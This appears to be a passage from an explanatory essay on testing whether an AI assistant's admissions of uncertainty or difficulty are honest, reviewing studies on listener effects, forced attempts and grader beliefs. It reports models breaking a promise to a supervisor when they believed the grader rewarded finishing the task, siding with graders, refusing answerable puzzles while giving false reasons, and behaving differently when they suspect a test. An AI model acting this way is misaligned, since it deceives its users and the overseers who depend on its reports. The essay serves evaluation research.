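A good doctor speaks differently to a frightened patient and to a colleague, so a change in wording need not be a fault. If the assistant in the example made its remark to lonely users on 10% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, those users would hear it twice as often as neutral users. The remark would still be eight times as likely on a hard task as on an easy one, so it would be as good a sign of difficulty for lonely users as for neutral ones.

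*DischargeSim* (2025), which simulated conversations with patients leaving hospital, found this harmless kind of difference. Anxious patients received more supportive replies than others, while the accuracy and completeness of the replies stayed fairly stable. The missing numbers in Jackson and colleagues' study are harder to defend, because patients tend to want numbers. Jackson and colleagues allow that the longer, more readable replies might suit some anxious users. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues consider it an open question how to tell poor calibration from socially appropriate hedging.

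One test is to show the replies to readers who can't see what the user wrote and ask them how likely each answer is to be wrong. If their estimates are equally accurate for every kind of user, the replies differ between users only in tone.

Some users may also hear more admissions because they ask harder questions. Company logs can't easily rule this out, but an experiment can, by giving every listener the same tasks. Even in an experiment, describing the user may change the question. Sadi and colleagues added "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this" to some safety questions. The share of answers with a safety warning rose to 99.2%, from 90.8% when the user gave no identity. But the added sentence suggests that the user is taking medication, which could justify caution by itself. Claims to be a physician or a researcher did not significantly change the share.

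The listener can also change how well the model performs. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to sound warmer had an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher than before on plain questions, and 8.9 points higher when the user expressed emotion. An assistant that gets more answers wrong for sad users should express more doubt to them. Researchers therefore have to measure both the failure rate and the rate of admissions separately for each listener.

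### Supplying what the model lacks

If an assistant says "I don't know" because it lacks a fact, giving it the fact should end the admission. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) gives an early example of this in a model trained to estimate whether it knew an answer. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer to an obscure question, and 78% when it was given a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

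The test also works by taking information away. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model answered questions about videos using 18 frames and then only 6, but its confidence changed by less than 6%. Six frames may be enough for many questions, so a fair test also has to check how far accuracy falls.

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, made that comparison with GPT-4o-mini, cutting a passage in stages and asking each question ten times. On 148 questions chosen because the answer depended on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% when the passage was gone. The most common answer still made up 52% of the samples on average. Sometimes the model showed no doubt at all. Without a passage about American football, it consistently took "AFC" to mean the Asian Football Confederation instead of the American Football Conference. The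 same kind of consistent error appeared on 41 of 400 questions.

The supplied text must contain the answer. *CLADE* (2026) gave models pages that named only the answer's broad category. Qwen2.5 7B declined 55.3% of the questions when given such a page, compared with 83.8% when given an unhelpful one. Many of the extra answers were wrong. So a model that stops saying "I don't know" may have mistaken related material for an answer.

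The same study shows why an unhelpful page is a better comparison than no page. Adding an unhelpful page raised the rate at which models declined by an average of 28.5 points. Researchers who compared a helpful page only with an empty prompt would miss this effect.

When an assistant says it can't do something, the missing item is usually a tool or permission, while for "this is hard for me" it is whatever would let the model succeed every time.

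### Asking for an attempt anyway

Ling and colleagues took the puzzles that three commercial models had marked "Unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every puzzle had an answer, yet when asked why they had declined, the models described the puzzles as unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggered many of the refusals. But a score of 66% doesn't mean that the models knew two-thirds of the answers. If they knew a share *k* and guessed the rest,

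*k* + ½ (1 − *k*) = 0.66, which gives *k* = 0.32.

They would then have known only about a third. "Unknown" was also informative. Without the option, the models were right on 79.4% of all the puzzles. They had declined about 34.5% of them, so their accuracy on the others must have been roughly

(0.794 − 0.345 × 0.66) ÷ 0.655 = 86%.

The models did worse on the puzzles they had declined, which is what we would expect if their refusals partly reflected real doubt. The refusals passed the test in this respect, but the models' stated reason for refusing failed it.

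The researchers also replaced "Unknown" with irrelevant words such as "Cerulean", and the models chose those almost as often. Ling and colleagues see this as evidence that models imitate the form of abstaining. A more charitable reading is that the models had real doubts and used whatever spare option they were given. One model explained that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

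A forced attempt is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. Repeated success on a task whose answer is hard to guess shows the model had the ability, while a failure might come from a half-hearted attempt. Researchers should also tell the model to try tasks it was already willing to do, in case the instruction itself changes performance.

### Changing what the model believes its grader wants

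The other tests can show that an admission depends on a limit or on the listener's mood, but not whether it also depends on the model's beliefs about its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for studying such beliefs. The method was developed at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The paper calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

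Telling a model what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because the model may not accept the claim or may detect a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that treat a claim about the grader as true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

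A single belief would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code and begins to use it, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the opposite. The other learns the reverse. The measure is

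grader gap = rate of *f* in the first copy − rate of *f* in the second copy.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Other versions replace the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

Researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then either break the promise or fail the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought would earn reward.

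*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a check of the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the gap pointed to the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The evidence from o3 also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short tasks.

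Højmark and colleagues did not measure statements such as "this is hard for me", but their design could be adapted to them.

| | Copy A learns that | Copy B learns that |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards | frequent admissions, even on easy tasks | admissions only when failure is likely |
| Users prefer | admissions only when failure is likely | frequent admissions, even on easy tasks |

Researchers would then compare the two copies on easy tasks. If copy A admitted difficulty on 30% of them and copy B on 5%, the model would be following the grader. If the figures were reversed, it would be following its users, which is also a tactic. If both copies admitted difficulty on 5% of easy tasks and far more often on hard ones, the result would be evidence of honesty. Researchers would need to look at the rates as well as the gap between them, because if both copies were at 30% on easy tasks, the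 gap would also be zero, but the model would have a habit of false modesty that doesn't depend on either belief.

The documents might also make admissions more common in both copies simply by mentioning them so often. The early version of o3 similarly broke fewer promises after either set of documents than before. Testers should therefore give the original model the same tasks for comparison. A gap of zero could also mean that the copies failed to recall the documents while working, which Højmark and colleagues found to be a problem in some settings.

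### Models that recognise a test

An assistant might be careful to admit its limits only when it detects a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), reports that in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, the model said it might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model made such remarks too often for the results to be reliable.

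Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. It also cites work that found effects on covert actions, so the risk may depend on the kind of behaviour.

Tests of admissions have an advantage here because their requests can look much like normal use. For example, a user might ask about a spreadsheet and mention a lonely week. Researchers can also put each version in a separate conversation so that no conversation contains two of them. They can go further by putting the grader's supposed wishes in training documents instead of the conversation. Højmark and colleagues warn, though, that more capable models might learn to detect this too.

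### What users can check and what needs a developer

A user can try four of the five tests on a small scale. A user who hears "I'm not sure" can paste in the missing document and see whether the doubt disappears. After an "I can't do that", the user can ask the assistant to try anyway and check the result against a known answer. Users can also ask the same question in a calm tone and in an anxious one, using new conversations with memory turned off. Finally, they can compare the limits the assistant admits on easy tasks with those it admits on hard ones.

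These checks are better at exposing a false claim than at establishing a pattern. If the assistant opens a file it said it couldn't open, that one attempt shows the claim was false. But at the rates in the invented example, ten easy tasks would produce about three remarks for a lonely user and one or none for a neutral user, and that difference could be chance. Outside researchers can get a much clearer answer by sending hundreds of tasks, without access to the model's internals.

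Changing a model's beliefs about the grader requires training it further. Outsiders can do this with open models, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Outsiders can also compare stages of training when developers publish them. For the models behind most commercial assistants, they would need the company to provide early versions and a way to train them, as OpenAI did for Apollo.

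Only the developer can see whether an assistant began saying "this is hard for me" more often after a change to its training reward, or whether people who hear the remark stay longer or return more often. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing models during training, while the developer can still change the reward that reinforces the habit.
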